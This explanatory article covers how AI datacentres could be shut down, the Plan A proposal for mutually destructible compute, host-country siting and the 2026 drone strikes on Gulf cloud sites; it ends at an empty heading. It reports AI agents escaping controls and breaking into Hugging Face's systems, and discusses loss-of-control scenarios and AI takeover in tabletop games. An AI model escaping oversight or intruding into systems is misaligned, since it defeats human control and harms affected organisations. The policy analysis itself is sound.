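# Shutdown capacity for AI datacentres: where to build them, how to switch them off, and how shutdown plans fail

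## What it means to shut down an AI datacentre

An AI datacentre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised chips that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence systems. Shutting one down means stopping those chips from computing, by anything from a typed command to a missile strike. Several proposals for governing advanced AI depend on somebody being able to do this quickly. This switch holder might be the company that operates the site, its government, a rival state or an international body. Shutdown capacity is the equipment, legal authority and practised routine that the switch holder needs to stop a datacentre within a stated time.

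### The parts of a datacentre

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI datacentres through satellite images and permits. It counts buildings as one datacentre if they are close together (usually less than 10 km apart), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The usual measure of size is IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

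The runner-up, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful example because its construction is well documented. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its power at 946 megawatts, its computing capacity at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $35.8 billion. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which makes it possible to compare sites with different hardware (Colossus 2 uses the newer B200 and B300 chips). Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though for Colossus 2 it could also check them against the owner's stock-market filing.

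A shutdown can act on several parts of such a site:

- **The chips.** An operator can stop them with a software command. A designer could also make them depend on a signal from outside. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that each chip might need a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none came. A chip operating licence, a signed permission that expires, works on the same principle.
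- **The network links.** Cables to the outside world carry users' requests in and answers out. Cutting them isolates whatever is running inside, but the chips keep computing, and a job that needs nothing from outside can carry on.
- **The cooling.** Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and without cooling they must soon slow down or switch off. At Colossus 2 the chillers and condensers are large enough for Epoch AI to estimate the site's computing power from satellite pictures of them. An attacker can find them just as easily.
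- **The power supply.** Electricity may come from the public grid, from generators on or near the site, and from backup batteries. Colossus 2 has a battery facility and draws on gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so a utility that opens a breaker does not necessarily stop a chip.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." Deciding what the cutoff should shut down is harder. Three companies use Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software firm Cursor. An operator could stop one company's model and leave most of the building running, or shut down the whole building and stop all three companies' work there.

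### Training and serving

Datacentres do two main kinds of work with AI models, training and serving. In training, a very large number of chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. Serving, also called inference, means running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Much the same chips can do both jobs.

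Training and serving differ in how far an operator can spread them out. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, which favours putting them in one place. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models, and finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. When serving a model, each running copy handles its own requests independently, so an operator can put copies in dozens of cities, and has commercial reasons to do so.

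Serving a model also takes far less compute (computing power) than training one. So, as *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out, the places able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places able to create one. Epoch AI's list, for example, mostly leaves out sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts, which are harder to find and together may use a significant amount of power.

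Switching off the few largest datacentres does a lot to delay the next model but much less to stop existing ones. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore treat restrictions on training and on inference as separate capacities. They argue that measures aimed only at training lose much of their relevance if dangerous systems already exist.

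### Suspend, disable, destroy

Shutdowns also differ in how hard they are to undo.

Suspending a datacentre means stopping its work in a way that allows a restart within hours. Developers routinely save the state of a training run at intervals, so engineers can resume it from the last save. OpenAI suspended training in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause lasted two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, and OpenAI chose its length.

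Disabling means stopping the work until someone makes repairs or grants new permission. Anthropic needed new permission in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for every customer. Officials telephoned at 1:15 and gave the company 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the written directive arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Technically, the two models were only suspended and needed no repairs, but the legal order meant they could not return without the government's permission. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days, when the government lifted its restrictions, as Axios' *Trump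 administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

Some shutdowns last until the datacentre is repaired, as happened in the Gulf. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from putting out the fires (Fortune, 2026). Eight weeks later, Amazon still expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). These were ordinary cloud facilities, but AI datacentres also have the parts that failed.

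Destroying a datacentre means leaving nothing that can restart, so the owner has to build a replacement. The Gulf strikes did far less damage than that. The construction of Colossus 2 gives a rough idea of how long rebuilding could take. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025. The first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by mid-October, under eight months later, and the site reached its present size in June 2026, after a little under sixteen months. The builders had an existing building next door and could buy all the chips they needed. An owner with spare chips in a warehouse might match that pace after a strike, but one who could not buy any would have an empty building. Most of the delay from destroying a datacentre therefore probably depends on whether the owner can get chips.

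### An emergency stop and an enforcement tool

People who call for a kill switch (any mechanism that stops a datacentre or its chips on command) tend to want it either as an emergency stop for an AI system that has escaped its operator's control or as a way to enforce an agreement between states. They often do not say which, even though the two purposes require nearly opposite designs.

Colgan and colleagues use RAND's definition of a loss-of-control emergency, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They list the possible responses in order of escalation, starting with monitoring. Next, the developer or cloud provider revokes the system's passwords and network access, then the developer shuts down the model, and then the datacentre's operator shuts down the facility. The authorities step in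 only after that, compelling network companies to disconnect the site and, as a last resort, having the electricity cut. Private companies carry out the first four steps, so the developer or operator is the natural switch holder, with its own government as backup if it will not or cannot act.

The stop has to come within minutes or hours, because software can copy itself. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that if an AI spread like a computer worm, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at once, device by device (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). OpenAI's new procedures require monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

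At that speed there will be false alarms, which is a strong reason to make an emergency stop reversible. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill now before Congress, takes this approach. It would require large AI companies to maintain the means to stop their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to stop those systems after a serious incident. The company would then have to preserve the model weights and operating records, which would keep the evidence for investigators and allow a restart.

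In the enforcement case, by contrast, two states have agreed to limit AI development, and one of them breaks the agreement or withdraws. The AI systems are still under their owner's control, and the operator and its government are the parties that others need to stop. A switch that only they can use is therefore useless to the other side. The rival state or an international body has to hold the switch, or each state has to hold one over the other, as in Plan A, the US–China deal that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommended in July 2026.

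Speed matters here too, but the deadline is longer. The shutdown must be complete before the defecting state reaches the capability that the agreement forbade, and the time the state needs to get there is called the breakout time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes the same point about a world without any agreement, in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Each state must be able to detect a rival's progress and strike before the rival gains a decisive advantage. The breakout time is probably weeks or months, though it would be shorter for a state that had prepared its exit in secret or whose AI systems were speeding up its own research. Enforcement requires at least disabling the site, and perhaps destroying it, because an owner who can restart a suspended site as soon as the inspectors leave has lost only a few days.

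Separating emergency stops from enforcement also clears up some of the public argument. A standard objection to kill switches, stated in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), is that none could work because strong AI systems run across many machines and have no single plug to pull. This is a serious difficulty for an emergency stop if the system has already spread, but much less of one for enforcement, where the main target is a very large number of chips at a known address. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down AI systems that are still confined to datacentres "relatively technically straightforward". It would also be a mistake to expect a domestic law such as the AI Kill Switch Act to reassure China, because the American switch would remain under American control. A plan that needs both an emergency stop and enforcement will most likely need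 two mechanisms.

### The capacity to stop and the decision to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that regards human extinction as the likely result of present AI development. Barnett and Scher, who belong to its governance team, distinguish the capacity to stop AI from the decision to use it, a distinction that appears in much of the later work. They call the capacity an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure with which a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They call the decision a "Halt", a global moratorium that might last for decades.

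Their Off Switch is meant for both emergencies and a lasting moratorium. They divide a Halt into an emergency response to any acute danger, a pause of months to years, and then a long-term moratorium. The emergency stage is optional, because governments might act before anything has gone wrong. But they consider emergency measures insufficient on their own, because these would not give researchers enough time to learn how to build such systems safely.

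MIRI wants the Halt but asks first for the Off Switch. Its argument is roughly that governments do not now agree that a Halt is necessary, and may come to agree only when the danger is close, while much of the infrastructure takes a long time to build. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that datacentre-level controls faced no technological hurdles, but that controls inside the chips lacked even working prototypes. They also warned that tracking the world's AI chips gets harder the longer it is delayed. If construction begins only after everyone agrees to stop, they will have no means of carrying out the agreement. Building the capacity commits nobody to using it, and a government that thinks the talk of extinction is overblown might still want to be able to shut down an AI system in the hands of terrorists.

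The argument that building shutdown capacity commits nobody to using it is persuasive when a government holds the switch for datacentres on its own soil. Even then, Barnett and Scher warn that an authoritarian government might abuse the capacity, hackers might break into it, and a misaligned AI might use it to shut off its competitors. They think careful design and multilateral control can contain the danger of abuse. The argument looks weaker when a rival holds the switch. A state that lets another state disable its datacentres gives something up as soon as the mechanism works, even if nobody ever decides on a Halt, and it will want to know what it gets in return.

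## Why an agreement might need datacentres that can be destroyed

Under Plan A, a state that lets its rival disable its datacentres gets some protection in return, because neither country should be able to race much faster than it could before signing if the agreement collapses. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan mainly aims to delay superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* explains that the plan, written as a scenario, is a recommendation and not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, discussed it at length in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The team estimates a 5–20% chance that something like it happens.

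### How a pause can speed up the next race

Plan A tries to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make years of progress in months. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028. He fears that people would then lose control of AI systems, or that one company or country would gain an overwhelming lead before anyone else could react.

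The essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, sets out the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to datacentres that both sides can audit. Training would continue there under a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would hold the limit at about the level of the best human experts, then use systems at that level to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Companies would have to publish their research, and governments could ban any method that looked too dangerous.

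These rules hold back software, meaning the algorithms for building and training AI, much more than they hold back hardware. Compute keeps growing throughout, and most of the capability gain comes from running familiar kinds of model on more chips.

That becomes a problem if the agreement ends early, and Alexander expects such agreements to end. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The argument for being able to destroy datacentres then runs roughly as follows:

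1. The speed of AI research depends heavily on how much compute the researchers have.
2. During the agreement, compute grows while the most dangerous research waits.
3. If the agreement collapses, companies and governments resume that research with all the new compute.
4. The new race therefore leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes than the old one would have.
5. Parties that foresee this should arrange in advance to get rid of the new compute if the agreement collapses.

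In Kokotajlo's example, a country is one year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, with more compute and several more years of progress, it might be only one month away. Its rivals would then have a month to respond, instead of the year or so they would have had without an agreement.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Kokotajlo lists four principles for Plan A: buying time, publishing research, spreading AI widely and reversibility. Reversibility means that if the deal breaks down, the parties return to roughly the compute they had when it began. The proposed method is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the other's post-deal compute but would have to assume that doing so meant losing its own.

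Kokotajlo would arrange this in two ways. Engineers could make every new chip depend on a code sent regularly by the rival country. Each country could also build its new datacentres in a third country where the rival could easily seize them. If the rival tried to, Kokotajlo expects the owner's staff would wreck the chips to stop the rival from using them. Either way, the owner would suffer a large economic loss, but nobody would have to fire missiles at its home territory. He accepts that the destruction could still lead to a world war, and wants to make that less likely.

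Kokotajlo describes three situations in which a country might use this power. A rival might start an intelligence explosion in the open and ignore all protests. It might stop letting others see what its datacentres are doing. Or the two countries might go to war over something else, such as Taiwan. The plan includes much less detail about who would decide, and by what procedure.

An earlier form of this idea is deterrence by sabotage, which needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named it mutual assured AI malfunction. Under that approach, saboteurs attack whatever they can reach, whereas under Plan A the parties would deliberately make their datacentres vulnerable, but only those built after signing.

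### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks Plan A could make things worse if the destruction does not happen. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares the agreement to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with structures made of dry tinder to study the fire safely.

Davidson takes the figures from the scenario, in which the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly from 2034. The stock is about 100 times larger by 2033 and about 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times faster than it would have before the deal, and a year's progress would take about two weeks.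 If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and a year's progress would take a day or less.

New algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel an intelligence explosion if someone broke the pause. Companies would keep publishing algorithms, including ones that the governments had forbidden anyone to use, and a defector could use them all at once. More companies and countries would also become able to start an explosion. Davidson worries that this would make the pause unstable, because a government that feared a rival was about to defect would be tempted to defect first.

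How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson argues that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up could not add much risk. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A would create a new danger by removing the shortage. A shortage of compute might in fact prevent an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that an explosion requires, among other things, that research labour can readily substitute for research compute. If it cannot, scarce chips would hold back even a very large workforce of AI researchers.

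### How much would the parties have to destroy?

A simple calculation, which is not a forecast, illustrates how hard it is to get back to the starting position. Suppose that a project needs 12 months to reach superintelligence with pre-deal compute, and that research speed grows as compute to the power 0.7. This exponent matches the AI Futures Project's estimate, since a tenfold change in compute then changes research speed about fivefold (10^0.7 ≈ 5). If *C* is the available compute as a multiple of the pre-deal amount, the project needs 12 / *C*^0.7 months.

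Suppose also that the pre-deal chips survive. Davidson notes that under Plan A, countries keep an amount of compute equal to their pre-deal holdings in "cold storage", where the rival cannot destroy it. If total compute has grown 100-fold, 99 of the 100 units are post-deal. Destroying 90% of those leaves 9.9 units. Adding the one in storage brings *C* to 10.9, so the project needs about 2.3 months.

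| Share of post-deal compute destroyed | Time needed after a collapse in 2033 (100 times pre-deal compute) | Time needed after a collapse in 2040 (10,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 90% | 2.3 months | 3 days |
| 99% | 7.4 months | 2 weeks |
| 99.9% | 11.2 months | 2.2 months |
| All | 12 months | 12 months |

Destroying most of the compute built under the deal would achieve little. By 2033, that compute would have shortened the breakout time by eleven and a half months. Destroying 90% of it would restore less than two of those months, and destroying the next 9% would restore another five. A few surviving sites or a stock of undeclared compute could therefore undo much of the benefit. The share that must be destroyed to get the same benefit also rises the longer the deal lasts. Destroying 99% of this compute in 2040 would leave a race about as fast as destroying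 none of it in 2033.

The exponent is uncertain. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the 2033 figures would be 1.9 months with nothing destroyed, 4.6 months with 90% destroyed and 9.1 months with 99% destroyed. These figures are less alarming, but partial destruction still falls well short of restoring the original year.

The shortest times in the table are probably too short. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result won't produce it on the first day, however many chips are available. The calculation also gives one project the whole world's compute, when a defector would have only its own share. But 12 months is too long for a case in which the parties destroy everything, because researchers would keep whatever they had learned during the agreement,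 and Kokotajlo himself says that you cannot really uninvent algorithms.

China would also not welcome a return to the starting position. In the scenario, the US has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but the chips in cold storage are still divided as they were before the deal, with 80% for the US and 8% for China. Davidson calculates that destroying all the other chips would reduce China's compute from about half of the US total to a tenth of it.

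### Could they do it, and would they?

Davidson sees three obstacles: the other party might fail to detect a violation, fail to destroy the compute quickly enough, or be unwilling to destroy it. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a delay of even a few days in detection or destruction could be too long. A defector might tamper with the monitoring equipment, start in secret and keep copying its model weights and discoveries to somewhere safe. It would then have a head start in rebuilding after its datacentres were destroyed.

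To help detect violations, Kokotajlo proposes that research datacentres publish logs of their work as it happens, so that rival companies, foreign governments and academics can all check them. With monthly inspections, an unscrupulous company would have a month between visits to break the rules. Having more observers would surely help against a company that breaks the rules where people can see it, but would help less against Davidson's defector, who has corrupted the monitoring. Datacentres that serve customers would also stay private under Plan A, so the parties would need some other assurance that nobody was doing research there.

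Davidson's main worry is that no government would be willing to carry out the attack Plan A requires. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation and so holds back, whereas Plan A needs the injured party to attack even though it expects retaliation. If the US defected, China would have to sacrifice its own datacentres to destroy America's, and its citizens and companies would certainly suffer immediate losses. A defector with working chip factories could soon replace its datacentres, and one with billions of robots could soon replace the factories. Plan A therefore also puts factories and robots where the rival can destroy them, which by the 2030s means most of the physical economy.

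Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and thinks it should be. If destroying compute cost little, governments would threaten it over tariffs. With a high cost, they would use it only to stop something they feared even more, and would handle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He also accepts that governments might lose their nerve. For example, a new American president might favour AI, alignment research might have gone fairly well, and US companies might say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries, doubtful but not terrified, might then decide that things will probably be fine and leave the datacentres standing. Kokotajlo still considers this much better than the present course, because the world would have had several extra years to study the problem.

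If the alternative is no agreement, Plan A's few years of slower and more open research are worth a good deal even if the datacentres are never destroyed. But a government could also sign an agreement to build much less compute. Plan A compares worst with that option in the case Kokotajlo describes, because its large new stock of chips survives and the race resumes at full speed.

### Leaving the compute unbuilt

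Davidson leans towards an agreement that would ban new datacentres and chip factories, at least at first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, the parties could start building again, but building takes a long time, and there would be nothing to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it.

He still prefers to build more chips, partly because governments can destroy chips but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI system are more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can check. A more efficient design might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read, and researchers would probably reach such designs sooner under an agreement that relied on better software.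 Safe methods may also need more compute. If one needs ten times as much, a world with a fixed supply of chips must work ten times more slowly, while a world with plenty of chips can avoid that delay. New chips also supply the economic growth that Plan A promises the public.

Davidson grants that scaling up hardware is probably safer for alignment and calls this "a big deal". But a ban on new compute would also create a growing risk. Developers would enter any new race with old chips and much better algorithms, so they might need far less than 12 months. Better software is also easier to steal than a datacentre, which would help any secret project. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the destruction would work. In a supplement to the scenario, Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, similarly considers the new datacentres a good idea only if rapid scaling brings large benefits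 and both the verification and the destruction are reliable.

Others would restrict hardware more severely. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a contributor from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario, favours heavy limits on the supply of compute and thinks these alone might buy 15 to 30 years. Another commenter would go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print circuits onto silicon. This commenter guesses that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed agreement, and trusts governments to control physical objects much more than to control algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, though a secret project would matter more if nobody else was making progress.

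MIRI's proposed agreement is stricter about AI itself, and would forbid superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working on alignment with AI's help are likely to settle on wrong answers. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports that Soares thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

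Even a moratorium on AI development needs a policy on chips. Another commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement warns that if chips kept getting cheaper and better for several decades, the race after a moratorium could be so fast that the moratorium did more harm than good. A limit on how companies use their chips has a similar weakness if the chips remain. The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises that began with the US and China wanting a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, governments restricted the compute used for AI development without seeing what developers did with it. Alignment research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI soon took over. Two games run by advocates of transparency are weak evidence, but they show that a limit on use can be lifted in a day.

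The two countries would also give up different things. Under Plan A, the US would let its share of the world's compute fall from 80% to 35%, and Davidson fears that China could win a race that began with all those chips intact. A ban on new compute would preserve the American lead in chips, so China would have to accept about a tenth of America's compute for as long as the ban lasted. China might well refuse unless the agreement also stopped the US from using its advantage. MIRI's agreement would do more to remove that advantage. Its drafters accept that the US would lose its technological lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and that some of AI's benefits would be forgone.

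Davidson argues for starting with the ban because it is easier to reverse. Governments can lift a ban on new compute later, though they will then have to wait for datacentres to be built. If they build first and then find that the destruction would not work, they must persuade their own industries to dismantle the new datacentres. The illustrative figures also support starting with the ban. If a government can count on destroying only 90% of the new compute, it can hardly undo the build-up, so it would be wise to test the means of destruction before building much that depends on them.

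## Choosing where to build

In a shutdown, a datacentre's location determines who could reach it, how soon, how many people might die, and who would end up with the chips. Proposals for AI agreements variously place datacentres in another country, in a remote part of the owner's own country, or at a site run by an international body, or leave them where they are. Some companies also plan to put them in orbit.

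Restrictions on location cost money, mostly through delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, compared countries as places to build and found that speed mattered most. For an American facility, a one-year delay would cost more than a doubling of the electricity price, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. An owner could therefore tolerate expensive electricity much more easily than a site that first needed a road, a power station and a new treaty.

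### Third-country siting

Under Plan A's third-country siting, each power builds its new datacentres in another state, within its rival's reach. In the plan's example, the US builds in Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, and China builds in Canada, which borders the US. Each power's new chips would then be near its rival and far from its own army.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapsed, China could annex the American datacentres and the US could annex the Chinese ones. By contrast, he said, a Chinese missile strike on a datacentre in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. He calls third-country siting the "very blunt, dumb approach" and values it for that reason. Someone might hack the chip codes that Plan A also relies on, but a building in Mongolia is harder to fake.

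Politicians may dislike both methods. Some people told Kokotajlo's team that the US would never build its datacentres in Mongolia. Others distrusted a lock inside the chips and preferred something that troops could blow up. The team included both methods in the plan, partly because it could not tell which would be less unpopular.

The rival could reach such a site with missiles or drones from across the border in minutes or hours, and with ground troops in perhaps a day or two, depending on the distance and any resistance. In open country, few bystanders would be at risk.

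What happens to the chips is less certain. Kokotajlo counts on the owner's staff to wreck them in time, but a large site might hold 400,000 chips in racks of 72, or about 5,600 racks. If 100 people each needed ten minutes to ruin a rack, the job would take more than nine hours. They would also have to erase any model weights on the site's disks, and soldiers could well arrive before they finished.

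Any chips that survived would then belong to the rival. If a tenth of the world's post-deal chips survived a collapse in 2033, after the hundredfold growth in compute, they would provide about ten times all the compute that existed before the deal. A government that expected to capture even a small share intact would therefore have a reason to end the agreement. Third-country siting seems to need either a destruction mechanism that the builders install from the start or a rival that is content to bomb the site without seizing the chips.

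### What the host country can do

The host country has to agree to the datacentres. When Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Kokotajlo, suggested that Canadians might protest, he answered that the parties could pick a different country. He thinks plenty would volunteer in return for money or other concessions. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and may fear being left out of the AI economy. It could ask to see what the datacentres are doing, or to own part of some of them. *Introducing Plan A* lists datacentres on their own territory among the benefits that other countries would receive for following the US–China rules.

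Willing hosts are probably easy to find, but suitable ones may not be. The host must be close to the rival, too weak to keep the rival out, and able to supply enough electricity. Two sites the size of Amazon and Anthropic's at New Carlisle would draw roughly as much power as Mongolia uses at its peak, so the Americans would have to bring their own power stations. Few countries border China, would welcome American datacentres and could not defend them, and those countries will know how few alternatives the Americans have.

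Once the datacentres are running, the host country's police can enter the buildings, its grid company can cut the power, and its border officials can turn away inspectors, engineers or spare parts. Kokotajlo accepts that hosts would gain "hard power over the GPUs", because they too could destroy the chips, and calls this a huge concession. He would not want North Korea to have that power. He expects complicated negotiations over who may destroy what, and thinks it very plausible that they would fail.

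The host's relations with its large neighbour also matter. Canada would probably seize Chinese datacentres if Washington asked, so the United States would not need to send troops. Mongolia might find it hard to refuse if Beijing asked it to seize American ones. Each owner would therefore depend on a government with more reason to please the owner's rival. This helps if the aim is to make chips easy to destroy, provided the rival asks only after a real violation.

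Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states whose governments would bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits. Friedman also doubts that vulnerable datacentres would keep the peace. Nuclear forces deter because enough of them would survive a first strike, whereas an exposed datacentre would not. Its owner might therefore rush to use it while it could, and a rival might seize it, sabotage it or destroy it during a false alarm.

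The danger of seizure looks especially serious, because an attacker could use a captured datacentre but not a destroyed one. The host country would bear much of the danger. Friedman points out that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A country that offered its land would therefore be accepting a nearly even chance that two nuclear powers would consider attacking it in that time.

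### The Gulf as a test case

The Gulf states are the closest existing example of third-country siting, though they have never agreed to let anyone destroy the datacentres they host. American companies own or rent the sites, the host countries are small, and Iran, which is hostile to the US, is just across the water.

Consent was no obstacle in the United Arab Emirates, which spent years trying to become a world centre for data processing and lobbied American officials for permission to buy AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In May 2025 it announced that OpenAI would take 1 gigawatt of a 5-gigawatt complex, which would be about as large as New Carlisle. The UAE can also build quickly, and the Carnegie Endowment ranks it among the best places in the world for an AI datacentre.

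Each side has some leverage in a deal like this. The US decides whether the chips may be exported, but once they arrive, the UAE controls the site's policing and electricity supply. If the UAE seized the chips, the US could still withhold repairs, software and the next generation of chips. That would harm the UAE over several years, but the threat would be a much weaker deterrent in a race that lasted a few months.

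Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's datacentres on 1 March 2026, shortly after the US and Israel began bombing Iran, showed that the UAE was exposed to attack. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, groups its datacentres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are physically separate datacentres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that customers can carry on if one fails. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones, as Tom's Hardware reported, and damaged one in Bahrain.

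The strike started a fire in one of the UAE zones, and emergency crews cut all power to the facility. At least 60 cloud services failed or slowed down, including basic ones such as rented computers and storage, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026). TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because they assumed a region would lose one zone at a time, and this region lost two at once. AWS advised customers to restore their work from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported.

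At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). But heise online's *After drone attack* reported that some customers' work was still running normally after two months, and that AWS had stopped charging for the region while it made repairs.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Iran attacked the Bahrain site again, with cruise missiles, after a June ceasefire broke down, and that Iranian state media claimed that the site had been destroyed. The March drones therefore did not cause all of the final losses in Bahrain.

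On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that it could not recover any data they had stored only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that had burned. AWS said it is replacing the damaged equipment and will report on progress in the coming months, but it gave no date for reopening (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the company designs its services to withstand.

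### What the strikes show about using force

A few drones can disable a datacentre for months. Fire, water and the loss of power do much of the damage, so the drones do not have to hit the computers. A neighbouring state could very probably stop an undefended site in a third country within hours of deciding to.

However, the attacker cannot choose how much damage a strike does. In the zone that burned, the attack looked at first like a power cut, then like several months of repairs, and finally like a permanent loss of data. A drone is therefore a poor choice for a government that wants to suspend a rival's datacentre as a warning and let it restart after talks.

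The attacks also left a good deal of capacity running. One UAE zone survived the first day, and some customers never had to stop. If an agreement required eliminating 99% of the new compute, that result would be a failure. To meet the requirement, an attacker would have to hit every building on a campus, check the results and probably strike again.

Most of the data survived too. According to Haranas, AWS said most customers had restarted in other regions, from backups or from copies they could still reach. An AI company would do the same with its model weights, so it would lose chips in a strike but still have the model.

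The strikes are weaker evidence about escalation. Iran was already at war with the US, so its attack on American property in the Gulf cannot show whether a strike in peacetime would start a war. Amazon's sites were also general cloud facilities spread over two countries. A gigawatt AI campus would be a bigger and more obvious target, and its owner might have installed air defences.

The host countries certainly suffered because of the connections of the companies they hosted. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of the 5-gigawatt complex, and the UAE was considering putting datacentres underground, according to Tom's Hardware. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that if the war delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the country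 would fall to fourth place in its ranking.

Third-country siting works only if the rival can reach the chips, so burying the datacentres would defeat its purpose. Burying them still makes sense for a host that wants to keep its customers, and a host that has been attacked once may insist on bunkers, air defences or a military alliance. The parties would have to forbid all of these in advance and then persuade the host to accept the risk of attack.

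### Remote sites at home

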